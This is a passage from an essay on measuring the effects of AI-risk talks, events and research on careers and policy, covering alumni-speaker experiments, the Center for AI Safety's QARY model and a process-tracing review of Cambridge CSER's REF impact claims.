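Field similarly gave the AI experts in the 2025 survey one of four texts at random, including a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor very general AI. Their views shifted slightly towards concern afterwards, but too little to be statistically convincing. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

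The number of groups matters as well as the number of people. Padilla-Angulo, Jorrat and colleagues (2026), in *Did you know that Economics is not only about money?*, tested a 15-minute talk on 1,313 Spanish secondary school students who were visiting a university. They randomly assigned 12 schools to hear the talk after the usual presentation about degrees and 14 to hear only the presentation. The main outcome, which they had published in advance, was whether a student listed economics among three preferred degrees.

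The talk appeared to raise the share of students interested in economics by 2.2 percentage points, from a base of 7.5%, but this could easily have been chance. Students at the same school have a lot in common, so the experiment was closer to a comparison of 26 schools than of 1,313 individuals. Chance had also put four of the five public schools in the group that heard the talk. Padilla-Angulo and colleagues calculate that they could have reliably detected only an effect of at least seven to nine points, roughly a doubling of interest in economics, so their result doesn't show that the talk failed.

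The talk may also have attracted some students and put off others. It raised interest in economics by about five to seven points among students who said they worried about people with less money than themselves. Interest appeared to fall by a similar amount among the other students, although that result was less certain. A third of the students didn't answer the question about money, and those who did answered it after the talk, so the finding needs repeating. Even so, it suggests that speakers on catastrophe may win over people who share their outlook while alienating others.

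Organisers should then ask again some months later, as Gates did with the AI researchers. People who have never had a long private conversation with the person asking, as those researchers had, are harder to keep in a study. In Melbourne about 42% dropped out between the two surveys, despite several reminders, a sticker and a $50 donation to a charity of their choice. One reader calculated that the remaining sample had less than a one in four chance of detecting differences of the size observed, and that a reliable test would have needed about 200 people in each group.

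Finally, organisers should count what people do after a talk. Official records are better than questionnaires for this, because they cover people who would never reply to a survey and aren't skewed by polite answers. A department can check who enrolled in a course on arms control, and anyone can look up whether a researcher has published on AI safety. Experiments in economics teaching have already used such records to test short talks.

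### What alumni speakers changed

*The impacts of same and opposite gender alumni speakers* (Patnaik, Pauley and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of introductory economics lectures at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the 2018–19 academic year. In the sixth week of term, graduates of the department visited some of the lectures and spoke for 15 minutes about their courses, their first jobs and how the degree had helped them. Patnaik and colleagues used transcripts to compare how often students from lectures with and without a visitor went on to an intermediate economics course, allowing for differences between professors and between semesters.

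The visits raised the share of students who continued by 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points, an increase of 9% to 12%. The effect differed sharply by gender. *More results on role models and the gender gap in economics* (2024), a blog post that uses the study's working paper, reports that male speakers raised the share of men who continued by 8.1 points, from 22.5%, and female speakers raised the share of women by 5.0 points, from 12.4%. Neither group of speakers had a detectable effect on students of the other gender.

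This design avoids most of the problems with the Harvard survey. It didn't use a questionnaire after the talk, so students who left early were still counted and nobody could give answers to please the speaker. The outcome was whether students later committed to a whole course. The comparison lectures show how many would have taken that course anyway, which a survey of a single audience cannot show.

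The comparison is only as reliable as the match between the two sets of lectures. Porter and Serra (2019), in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, describe an earlier experiment at Southern Methodist University in Texas. They randomly chose four of ten introductory economics classes for visits by two successful women who had studied economics there. Nearly all the same classes had run the year before with the same teachers, so they could also subtract any existing difference between the visited and unvisited classes.

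Women in the visited classes became eight percentage points more likely to major in economics, from a base of 9%. The share of women who took an intermediate course the following year rose from 11% to 22%. The visits made no difference to men. These are very large effects for a 15-minute talk, and they may not be typical, because there were only two speakers and four visited classes. Two students had interviewed a shortlist of graduates and chosen the most charismatic as speakers, so a randomly chosen speaker would probably do less well.

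The students also had to choose their next courses within months, and most had never met anyone who did the jobs the speakers described. A tenured physicist who hears a colloquium on nuclear weapons has no such choice and many more reasons to stay in their current work. Speakers who want to influence their listeners' careers should probably look for doctoral students choosing a thesis topic, or postdoctoral researchers about to apply for jobs.

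Both studies also examined what the extra economics students would otherwise have studied, which was mainly business at Wisconsin and the humanities in Texas. An organiser who recruits people to work on AI risk should likewise ask what they would otherwise have done, since a recruit who would have worked on preventing pandemics is a smaller gain than one who would have designed advertisements.

Email is a cheaper alternative to talks. Padilla-Angulo and colleagues describe an American trial in which a series of emails about economics raised the share of new students who completed an economics course by three percentage points, or about 20%. Other trials found that emails had no detectable effect on women, so talks may have an advantage with some audiences. A department could test this directly by emailing the comparison group the same information and sign-up link that the talk's audience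 receives.

The lecturer who wrote the blog post had tried inviting alumni too, but saw no great effect, found the visits hard to coordinate and gave them up. With no obvious comparison group, there was no way to tell whether they had worked. A single lecturer is bound to have this problem, because modest effects only show up in large numbers. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

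people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average rate of the action across the two groups and d is the difference between their rates. Detecting an effect like that of the female speakers at Wisconsin, where the rates were 12.4% and 17.4%, takes about 810 people in each group. At 40 people a talk, that means roughly 20 talks and 20 comparison departments. In practice it would take more, because colleagues in one department resemble each other, as pupils at one school do.

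The Physicists Coalition is one of the few organisers that made enough visits to run such a test. It could have visited departments in random order, emailed the sign-up link to those still waiting, and compared how many people contacted Congress from the visited and waiting departments.

### The Center for AI Safety's research-year model

Organisers who can't run an experiment sometimes build a model instead. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that released the statement on extinction risk that ControlAI shows to parliamentarians, published estimates of what its events had achieved. It needed a common unit to compare programmes as different as conference gatherings, prizes and student courses.

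The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is worth a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep AI systems working when someone feeds them inputs designed to fool them. The model adds up each participant's future research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L × R × P × D × K dt

The terms are:

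- S, how much the centre values an hour of the person's work compared with a research scientist's (10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student);
- A, the person's ability relative to the average in machine learning;
- L, the amount of research they do;
- R, the relevance of that research to AI safety, where adversarial robustness counts as 1;
- P, their productivity compared with their peak;
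- D, a discount that makes research 20% less valuable for each year of delay;
- K, the probability that they are still working in AI.

The model defines the benefit of an event as the total for all participants with the event minus the total without it. Someone has to supply a figure for the total without the event.

The centre explains the method with a simple invented programme. It costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers, each with the ability and value of an average scientist. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. With it, the relevance rises to 0.01 for the rest of a 60-year career. The benefit is

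100 × (60 × 0.01 − 0) = 60 QARYs

or 600 for every million dollars. This version leaves out the discount. At 20% a year, 60 years of research are worth only about four and a half years of research today, and the same programme yields about 4.5 QARYs instead of 60. The centre chose this rate because it thinks early work matters most in a field that is growing fast. People who think the best safety research will have to wait for more advanced AI would choose a very different one.

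The centre then applied the full model to a social gathering for people interested in safety and a workshop, both held at the NeurIPS conference. The workshop invited researchers to submit papers and offered about $100,000 in awards, some of them for authors who added an analysis of existential risk to their paper. For comparison, the centre estimated the value of paying a talented researcher to work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI system.

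| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, spending money on a party is about 170 times as cost-effective as spending it on a scientist. Much of the difference comes from the party's low cost, around $15 per attendee. The model counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes, based on the organisers' rough estimate.

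### How much depends on one small number

The rest of the social's advantage depends on how much it changed attendees' research. A reader who ran the published code found that the model raised the average relevance of that research from about 0.206 to 0.257, and thought an increase of a quarter was a lot to expect from a social event. The absolute increase is only 0.05, and the centre would get the same figure if one attendee in 200 moved into a field ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. With a little over 300 attendees, the 150 research years could therefore come from one or two people changing fields.

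All else equal, the benefit is proportional to the shift, so a shift of 0.005 would give 15 QARYs and 0.0005 would give 1.5. Because the social was so cheap, it would still match the scientist at a shift of about 0.0003, or roughly a one in a hundred chance that a single attendee changed field because of the social.

This makes the case for cheap events look very robust, but no questionnaire could distinguish a shift of 0.0003 from zero, or rule out a small negative effect if the party discouraged somebody. The centre got a positive figure by asking people with direct experience of the events what they believed attendees worked on before and afterwards, then weighting the answers by its own view of each research area's relevance. Organisers tend to remember the guest who changed direction, but they cannot as easily tell who would have done so anyway.

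The relevance scores matter just as much. The centre rated research on trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and research on making AI systems averse to seeking power as a hundred times as relevant. It estimated that a $65,000 prize for work on trojans would yield 26 QARYs and that a $50,000 prize for work on power aversion would yield 490, mostly because of the higher relevance score. The centre acknowledged that estimates based on two plausible views of relevance could differ more than a thousandfold.

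Critics pressed the centre on where its figures for changed research came from. One reader asked for the calculation and, after seeing the explanation, still couldn't tell why the organisers believed what they did. The reader wrote that this might be fine for an organisation that wants to turn its own intuitions into decisions, but that outsiders could learn little from it beyond what those intuitions were.

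The centre replied that the process was far from perfect and that it would rather survey participants before and after future events. It also argued that the programmes' ranking didn't depend much on these beliefs, because the assumed effects on research differed between programmes by a factor of only about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20.

The critic still objected because the factor of two came from the same beliefs. On the published figures, the workshop would rank above the social if its effect on people's research were about nine times larger than the centre assumed and the social's effect stayed the same. That is quite possible. Researchers spend weeks preparing a workshop paper, and some of these authors had to think through the risk of human extinction to win an award, while a guest at a social may remember little beyond a pleasant conversation.

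The critic's argument is stronger, but the model is still useful for less contentious decisions. The centre estimated that cutting $75,000 from the workshop's awards would lower its benefit from 360 to 250 QARYs, keeping about 70% of the benefit for a third of the cost. The estimate assumes that awards matter less than the event itself, but an organiser could test that by offering smaller awards one year and counting the papers. The model doesn't help with decisions about briefings, because it assigns no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

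The model also shows that organisers most need to measure whether attendees' research changes. The centre recommended comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group. The control group could be people who wanted to attend a session but could not because it clashed with another, as happened to some people in Teplitskiy and colleagues' conference data.

The expected effect is so small that it is hard to measure. Suppose 2% of machine-learning researchers would move into safety anyway over the next few years, and a social raises this to 2.5%, the one extra person in 200 that the centre's figure implies. By the same rule of thumb as before, a reliable test would need about 14,000 people in each group, so organisers would have to pool dozens of events. For a single event, organisers can instead find the one or two people who say it changed their direction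 and check their accounts against applications, emails and drafts from the time.

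## Judging claims of influence on policy

Checking people's accounts against documents from the time is also the most practical way to judge a claim that research changed government policy. Such claims are harder to check than claims about a talk, which happens on one evening in front of one audience. A law can take ten years to pass, and by then dozens of organisations may have asked for something similar. The people who know most about what happened also usually benefit if the research appears influential. Researchers want their next grant, campaigners want donations, and British universities receive public money partly for the influence they can document.

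In 2021 the University of Cambridge submitted an account of what its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had changed. The university claimed credit for a parliamentary group, a draft law, part of a European policy paper and an AI company's decision to hold back a model. Enough has happened since then to check each claim against other records.

### What the Research Excellence Framework rewards

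The Research Excellence Framework (REF) periodically grades British universities' research, and the results guide how about £2 billion of public money is distributed each year. In the 2021 exercise, impact outside academia counted for a quarter of the result, and panels gave each impact case study up to four stars. In England, only three-star and four-star work earns money, and four-star work counts four times as much as three-star work. Universities therefore have a strong reason to describe a respectable achievement as outstanding.

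A change counts as impact only if the research made a distinct and material contribution to it, without which the change would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. A university has very little space to defend this counterfactual claim. The form that Cambridge filled in for *Existential Risk* has no section for rival explanations, and allows roughly 750 words for the impact, six references to research of at least two-star quality and ten sources of corroboration.

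Cambridge listed twelve sources of corroboration.

| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Six testimonials | That people who knew the centre valued its work, and sometimes facts that only they knew |
| Two reports the centre wrote for a foundation | That the centre did the work |
| Advice the centre sent to the European Commission | What the centre asked for |
| Web pages of two policy conferences | That the conferences took place |
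| The final report of a United Nations meeting | What the meeting discussed and concluded |
| A papal encyclical on the environment | That the Pope took up climate change |
| Citations in a House of Lords report and an American government-led report | That their authors knew of a report the centre had co-written |

The testimonials are the main evidence of influence, because the other items mostly show that the centre was active. A testimonial can be good evidence of something only the witness knows, such as why they started a campaign. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because the witness has to guess that too. The university also chooses whom to ask and has no reason to submit an unenthusiastic reply.

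The six witnesses were the president of the Future of Life Institute, the vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the coordinator and the co-chair of the parliamentary group, a Finnish professor and a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Most had worked with the centre. None was a serving minister or civil servant, and none worked for OpenAI, whose decision the university claimed to have influenced. The professor's letter supports a claim that the centre inspired the Finnish government to commission a report, but a ministry official could have confirmed this more convincingly.

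Cambridge also published a summary, *Existential risk*, which repeats the main claims as fact and leaves out the list of evidence. Anyone who reads only the summary can't tell which claims are supported by a document and which by a friendly letter.

### How process tracing works

Process tracing tests a claim of influence by looking for the evidence that should exist at each step if the claim is true. Suppose a centre says that its advice led a ministry to change a policy. If the advice reached the ministry after the decision, the claim is false. Advice that arrived in time could have influenced the decision, but so could advice from anyone else who wrote to the ministry beforehand. Political scientists call this kind of check a hoop test, because a claim that cannot get through the hoop is ruled out.

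Other evidence would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. Examples include an internal memo in which an official proposes the change and credits the centre for it, or an unusual phrase or mistake that appears first in the centre's paper and then in the law. Finding such "smoking gun" evidence nearly proves the claim, but not finding it weakens the claim only slightly, since most officials don't write down where they got their ideas and many of their papers stay closed for decades.

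Adler's history of the 1972 missile treaty is largely an argument of this kind. Cambridge's claims are easier to test because they cover only a few years and many of the people involved published what they were doing.

### The parliamentary group

The first claim is that CSER created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest, and they have no formal powers. Cambridge says centre researchers set this one up because a paper had recommended it. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student affiliated with the centre, co-wrote the paper, which appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2018.

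The group already existed when the paper was published. Cambridge students founded it in October 2017 with the centre's support, according to Brian and Hilton (2021) in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*. That order would normally rule out the paper as a cause, but Brian and Hilton also say that the founders were following its recommendation and link to a preprint, so a draft had presumably circulated earlier. The centre hosted the group's secretariat in its first year. In a testimonial, the coordinator says that the group would not exist without the centre's research, which is believable because the same small circle in Cambridge produced both the paper and the group. Still, "students with the centre's support" is a more modest description of the founders than "CSER researchers".

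Starting a group does not in itself change policy. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021, and the secretariat claimed two policy successes in the second half of that period: a British government commitment to review how it assesses national risks, and a Scottish plan for a commissioner to represent future generations.

The first of these is unusually well documented. Sam Hilton, who worked for the secretariat, and his colleague Caroline Baylon had written a paper on risk management. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff emailed to say they would review the method behind the national risk assessment. The government made a public commitment in March 2021, in its review of defence and foreign policy, and the deputy national security adviser sent Hilton a letter thanking him for contributing to that review. Officials had less reason than the centre's partners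 to flatter the group, so these messages are better evidence than the testimonials. But officials write polite letters to many people, and in this one the adviser thanked Hilton for contributing to the review as a whole, not to this particular commitment.

The pandemic is an obvious rival explanation, since by late 2020 any government would have had reason to review how it assessed risks. Brian and Hilton acknowledge that their success came so easily that they might have been recommending something officials already planned to do.

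They scored each success in two ways. Attribution is the group's share of all the useful work that outsiders did to bring about the change. The counterfactual score is the likelihood that the change would not have happened without the group. The two can differ greatly. If ten organisations each do a tenth of the work and all ten are needed, each has an attribution of 10% and a counterfactual score of 100%.

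In 2025 Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, scored the successes again.

| Success | Attribution, 2021 | Attribution, 2025 | Counterfactual, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to review risk assessment | 85% | 50% | 67% |
| Plans for a Scottish commissioner | 95% | 45% | 95% |

The 2025 score for risk assessment also covers an earlier success, the creation of a House of Lords committee on risk. Hilton lowered the scores because other organisations had done much of the work of getting governments to follow through. The group had spent £63,500 over the 13 months and put the cost of a success at about £35,000. That is what one gets by counting each success according to its attribution:

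£63,500 ÷ (0.85 + 0.95) ≈ £35,000

With the 2025 scores, the same sum gives

£63,500 ÷ (0.50 + 0.45) ≈ £67,000

Even the higher cost would be good value if the changes were worthwhile. Hilton found noticeable improvements in how Britain identifies risks. The government now considers some risks over five years instead of two and relies less on "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, and the group's paper had raised both points. These changes are stronger evidence of the group's influence than the general promise of a review, although others had worked on the same recommendations. Scotland still had no commissioner by December 2025, and Hilton thought it somewhat unlikely to get one.

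The group lost its registration in March 2024, after a family emergency left it with no one to run the secretariat, and didn't hold events again until November 2025. Cambridge had cited the group's inquiry into long-term policymaking as part of activity that was "already having an effect", but the group had not published the inquiry's report by the end of 2025.

### The Future Generations Bill

Cambridge's second claim is about a bill that would make British public bodies consider the people who will live with their decisions. John Bird, a member of the House of Lords and founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, led the campaign for the bill. The university reports that Bird confirmed in a testimonial that without the centre's work, the campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist.

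The public record suggests a Welsh origin instead. The Welsh parliament passed a similar act in 2015, two years before the Cambridge group existed. Bird and the Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe, spoke to about 40 peers and MPs at Westminster on 27 November 2018. Bird lectured in Cardiff on 6 December (the date given in Cardiff University's *Event*, 2018). The Big Issue's *John Bird delivers annual Future Generations lecture in Cardiff* reports a plan to launch an all-party campaign in Parliament the following year. "We need a Future Generations Act for the UK," Bird said.

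The earliest contacts dated in Cambridge's case study are from 2019, when Bird became co-chair of the parliamentary group in February and visited the centre on 1 March. If there were no earlier contacts, the claim fails the hoop test, because Bird had already decided to campaign. Bird may have known the group before then, since it had been active in Parliament for a year, but the case study doesn't say so.

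Bird also credited Wales in later statements. When he announced the bill in June 2019, he told the Lords, "Where Wales has led, let us follow", according to The Big Issue's *Lord John Bird launches bid to create a new Future Generations Act*. In February 2022 he told them that the bill had started "very much as an imitation" of the Welsh act, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Debate* (2022). Even *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"*, on CSER's own website, describes the bill as modelled on the Welsh act.

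Bird also thanked the parliamentary group in 2022 and called it "sterling". The centre and the group probably helped turn an existing ambition into a parliamentary campaign. They advised on the drafting, and in 2021 the group's secretariat helped redesign the bill to appeal to Conservatives. Cambridge says that the draft also included some of the recommendations in the *Futures* paper, but it does not name any that were absent from the Welsh act. Such provisions would have been nearly conclusive evidence of the paper's influence.

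#### Weighing a testimonial with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a claim. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a reader who knows about the Welsh act thinks there is a 20% chance that Bird's campaign would not have started without the centre. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the claim is true, the university is almost sure to obtain a letter saying so, perhaps with a 95% chance. But if it is false, a grateful ally might still write a generous letter when asked, perhaps with a 75% chance. The letter changes the odds to

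0.25 × (0.95 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.32

which is a probability of about 24%. The reader was 20% confident before and has learned very little, because the letter was likely either way. A second letter from another ally would add less still if the same people had worked together and agreed on the story.

Now suppose that someone found an email from the summer of 2018 in which Bird's office told the centre that its paper had persuaded Bird to start a campaign. Such an email might survive in only 30% of cases where the claim is true, but in perhaps 2% where it is false. On its own, it would change the odds to

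0.25 × (0.30 ÷ 0.02) = 3.75

or a probability of about 79%. If a search found no such email, the probability would fall only to about 15%. A university that wants to convince sceptics should therefore look for documents that would be surprising if it were wrong, even though it will often find none.

The bill passed the House of Lords and reached the Commons in February 2022, but UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022) shows that it got no further than a first reading there. Bird introduced it again that July, and UK Parliament's record for the 2022–23 session shows that it again failed to become law. The government had said in 2020 that it could not support an earlier draft as it stood. The bill's failure doesn't count against the claim that the centre inspired it, but it makes that claim much less significant.

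### The European Commission's white paper

In February 2020 the European Commission published its plans for regulating AI. Cambridge claims that CSER had "a significant influence" on them through two written submissions and extensive discussions with the Commission's expert group on AI. The evidence given for this claim is a copy of CSER's own advice.

The centre's website carries two submissions that fit this description. *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Avin and Belfield) commented on the group's draft ethics guidelines during a consultation that ended on 1 February 2019, early enough to influence the final version. *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) is dated 15 June 2020, four months after the white paper came out. If that was Cambridge's second submission,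 it can't have influenced the white paper. It mainly recommended that the Commission keep the framework it had already proposed and not weaken it.

The earlier submission suggested several measures, most of them from a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that the centre had co-written. For example, developers could hire "red teams" to attack their systems, or assess the risks of a result before publishing it. If the centre had significantly influenced the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), some of these measures should be recognisable in it. But the white paper leaves the prevention of criminal misuse outside its scope and mentions malicious use only in passing. It mentions neither the centre nor existential risk.

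The Commission credited other sources: its president Ursula von der Leyen's promise of a European approach to AI, the rules some member states were preparing, and the expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Avin and Belfield had praised robustness and safety, which were already in the draft, and thought they worked best as separate requirements, but the final list combined them into one. The centre may have helped to keep both in. Its discussions with the expert group might also have mattered more than its written advice, but Cambridge gave no evidence of what anyone said in them.

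The centre has a more interesting claim to have influenced the law that followed, the EU's AI Act. The white paper had divided uses of AI into high-risk ones and the rest, and Belfield and colleagues asked the European Commission to consider several levels of risk. The Act does have several levels. But the German Data Ethics Commission had already proposed five, and the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports that academics and civil society groups often criticised the two-way division as too simple. The consultation drew 1,215 responses and more than 400 position papers, so the adoption of a popular request doesn't show whose advice the European Commission took.

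A less common request could be better evidence of influence. Belfield and colleagues also wanted developers to record the computing power they use to build, test and validate their systems. The white paper had proposed records of training methods and data but hadn't mentioned computing power. The law that the Commission proposed in April 2021 required developers of high-risk systems to document it. The request came before the proposed law and is specific enough to be worth following up. A researcher could search the other submissions for the same request, then ask the officials who drafted the clause where it came from. If hardly anyone else had asked for it, the centre would have a stronger claim to have influenced this clause than to have influenced the white paper.

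### OpenAI's delayed release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that could write fluent text, but published only the smallest version because it feared misuse. Cambridge claims that OpenAI was following a recommendation in the 2018 report on malicious use, which had suggested that AI developers assess risks before publishing some kinds of research.

The dates and content fit, but the report's list of 26 authors suggests a different account of who influenced whom. The case study identifies only four of them as Cambridge staff. Two others, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI when the report came out, and its first-named author, Miles Brundage, later joined the company. OpenAI had therefore adopted a recommendation its own employees had helped to write. The company had also said in its charter, published two months after the report, that it expected safety and security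 concerns to reduce how much it published.

The centre could still have influenced OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back. It organised the workshop behind the report with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and people from OpenAI may have formed their views there or found it easier to persuade colleagues once outside experts had agreed with them. To test this, we would need to know what Clark and Amodei thought before the workshop and whether anyone at OpenAI cited the report when making the decision. Cambridge instead offered a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, which worked with the centre on publication norms afterwards. The Partnership's programme lead could describe the debate that OpenAI had started, but was not an obvious witness to the company's reasons for withholding the model.

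The delay lasted nine months. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November 2019, according to Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*, which adds that other companies and universities adopted staged release. OpenAI later told an American government agency that it had published the full model because it had not seen significant misuse. It released the more capable GPT-3 in 2020 through a paid service instead, partly for safety and partly to earn money.

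That second motive makes it harder to claim that norms changed for good. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the model to itself, whatever academics recommend. GPT-2 is a clearer case because OpenAI wasn't selling it. Cambridge can fairly say that it helped to produce an early and influential argument for caution, and that people who had made the argument later acted on it. The case study makes this sound more like Cambridge giving instructions, and doesn't mention that OpenAI staff were among the authors.

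### Citations, interviews and comparisons

Process tracing takes a lot of work for each claim, so universities often count citations instead. Overton, a searchable index launched in 2019 and described by its owners as the largest of its kind, records which research papers policy documents cite. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) explains that these citations show how much attention research has attracted from policymakers, "or at least from authors of policy documents".

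A researcher on a committee's staff may add a footnote that no member of the committee reads. The malicious-use report appears in footnote 9 of a House of Lords report on AI and footnote 3 of an American one. These footnotes show that it reached the people who wrote those reports, but not what it contributed to their recommendations. Overton also indexes think-tank publications, so a centre can collect policy citations from its own allies. A private conversation that changes a minister's mind leaves no reference, and some organisations' records are much more complete than others'.

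Citations are more useful for finding leads than for measuring influence. The index records when one policy document cites another, so a researcher can trace an idea from a paper to a think tank to a ministry, even if the ministry never cited the paper. Universities write up only their successes, but newer tools might help correct this. *Overton Engage* (2026) presents a database that matches academics with opportunities to advise policymakers. If universities recorded every opportunity their staff took up, evaluators could count how often the advice had no effect.

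Interviews can fill gaps that citations leave, because officials know which arguments came up in meetings and which documents they read. But officials may forget, change jobs, or prefer to remember a decision as their own. They may also credit a centre out of politeness, which an interviewer can make less likely by asking first what led to a decision and mentioning the centre only at the end, if at all. An unprompted mention of the centre is much better evidence than agreement that it was helpful. Congressional staff credited Princeton's experts with the cut to the nuclear fuel partnership, but they did so in a review for the experts' funder.

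Surveys of partners are weaker evidence than either. In the parliamentary group's 2021 survey, every respondent agreed that the group had a positive impact on their work. But the group had approached its own contacts outside Parliament, and the percentages it published suggest that about eleven people responded.

Comparing a campaign with similar ones gives at least some idea of what would have happened without it. As with ControlAI, though, the result depends heavily on which campaigns the evaluator chooses. Wales is a useful comparison for the Future Generations Bill because it passed an act without the Cambridge group. Such laws therefore don't require the group's help, but without that help Westminster might not have taken up the idea when it did.

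Few studies have tried to isolate academics' influence on AI policy from everyone else's. One could compare what each group asked for with what it got, but this works only where the groups disagreed. In the European consultation, for example, 55% of citizens who responded wanted to ban remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Among academics, 15% wanted a ban and 39% wanted specific European rules or guidelines before anyone used it. The AI Act prohibits police from using such systems in real time in public places, with exceptions for serious cases. This fell short of the complete ban most of those citizens wanted but went further than rules alone, and governments had strong views of their own about policing. Academics got more or less what they wanted on the number of risk levels, but civil society had wanted the same thing.

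### What case studies can capture

Defenders of case studies point out that the most important effects of research may be the slowest. The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in 1979 that research seldom settles a particular decision and more often gradually changes how officials understand a problem. Researchers cannot test such an effect by randomly assigning half of a government to hear about existential risk for ten years. They also have only one House of Commons to study, whereas the Brazilian experiment on tax letters could compare more than a thousand municipalities.

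In CSER's guide for its own researchers, Rios Rojas and colleagues similarly argue that a conversation may improve an official's understanding without having any "direct, traceable outcome". They consider such conversations worthwhile because they build skills and contacts. In their checklist, they ask researchers what would have happened without their involvement. This is a better question than most on the REF form, but they also count a larger network and new skills as signs of success.

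The defence is right about slow change. When the centre opened, few governments discussed the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. Britain now funds research on AI safety, and a decade of meetings and reports by centres in Cambridge and Oxford probably contributed to that. An evaluator who accepted only randomised trials would have to ignore this evidence. But any centre that has existed for ten years could make the same argument, even one that had no influence, and the argument doesn't show how much credit belongs to researchers, campaigners, companies or the alarming progress of AI itself.

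A case study of slow change can still make testable claims. It can name the officials whose thinking changed, quote what they said before and after, and give the best rival explanation alongside its own. Universities could publish the full testimonials and disclose the witnesses' connections to the centre. None of this requires an experiment, and most of it would fit within 750 words if the case study made fewer claims.

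Timing is harder to fix because the REF rewards impact within a fixed period, so universities have to claim credit while a bill is still a draft or an inquiry is taking evidence. Hilton recommends that policy organisations review their claims after five years and again after ten, and doing so halved the group's share of the credit for Scotland's plans. The REF form includes a question about whether a case study continues an earlier one, but a university has little reason to submit a follow-up about a bill that never became law.
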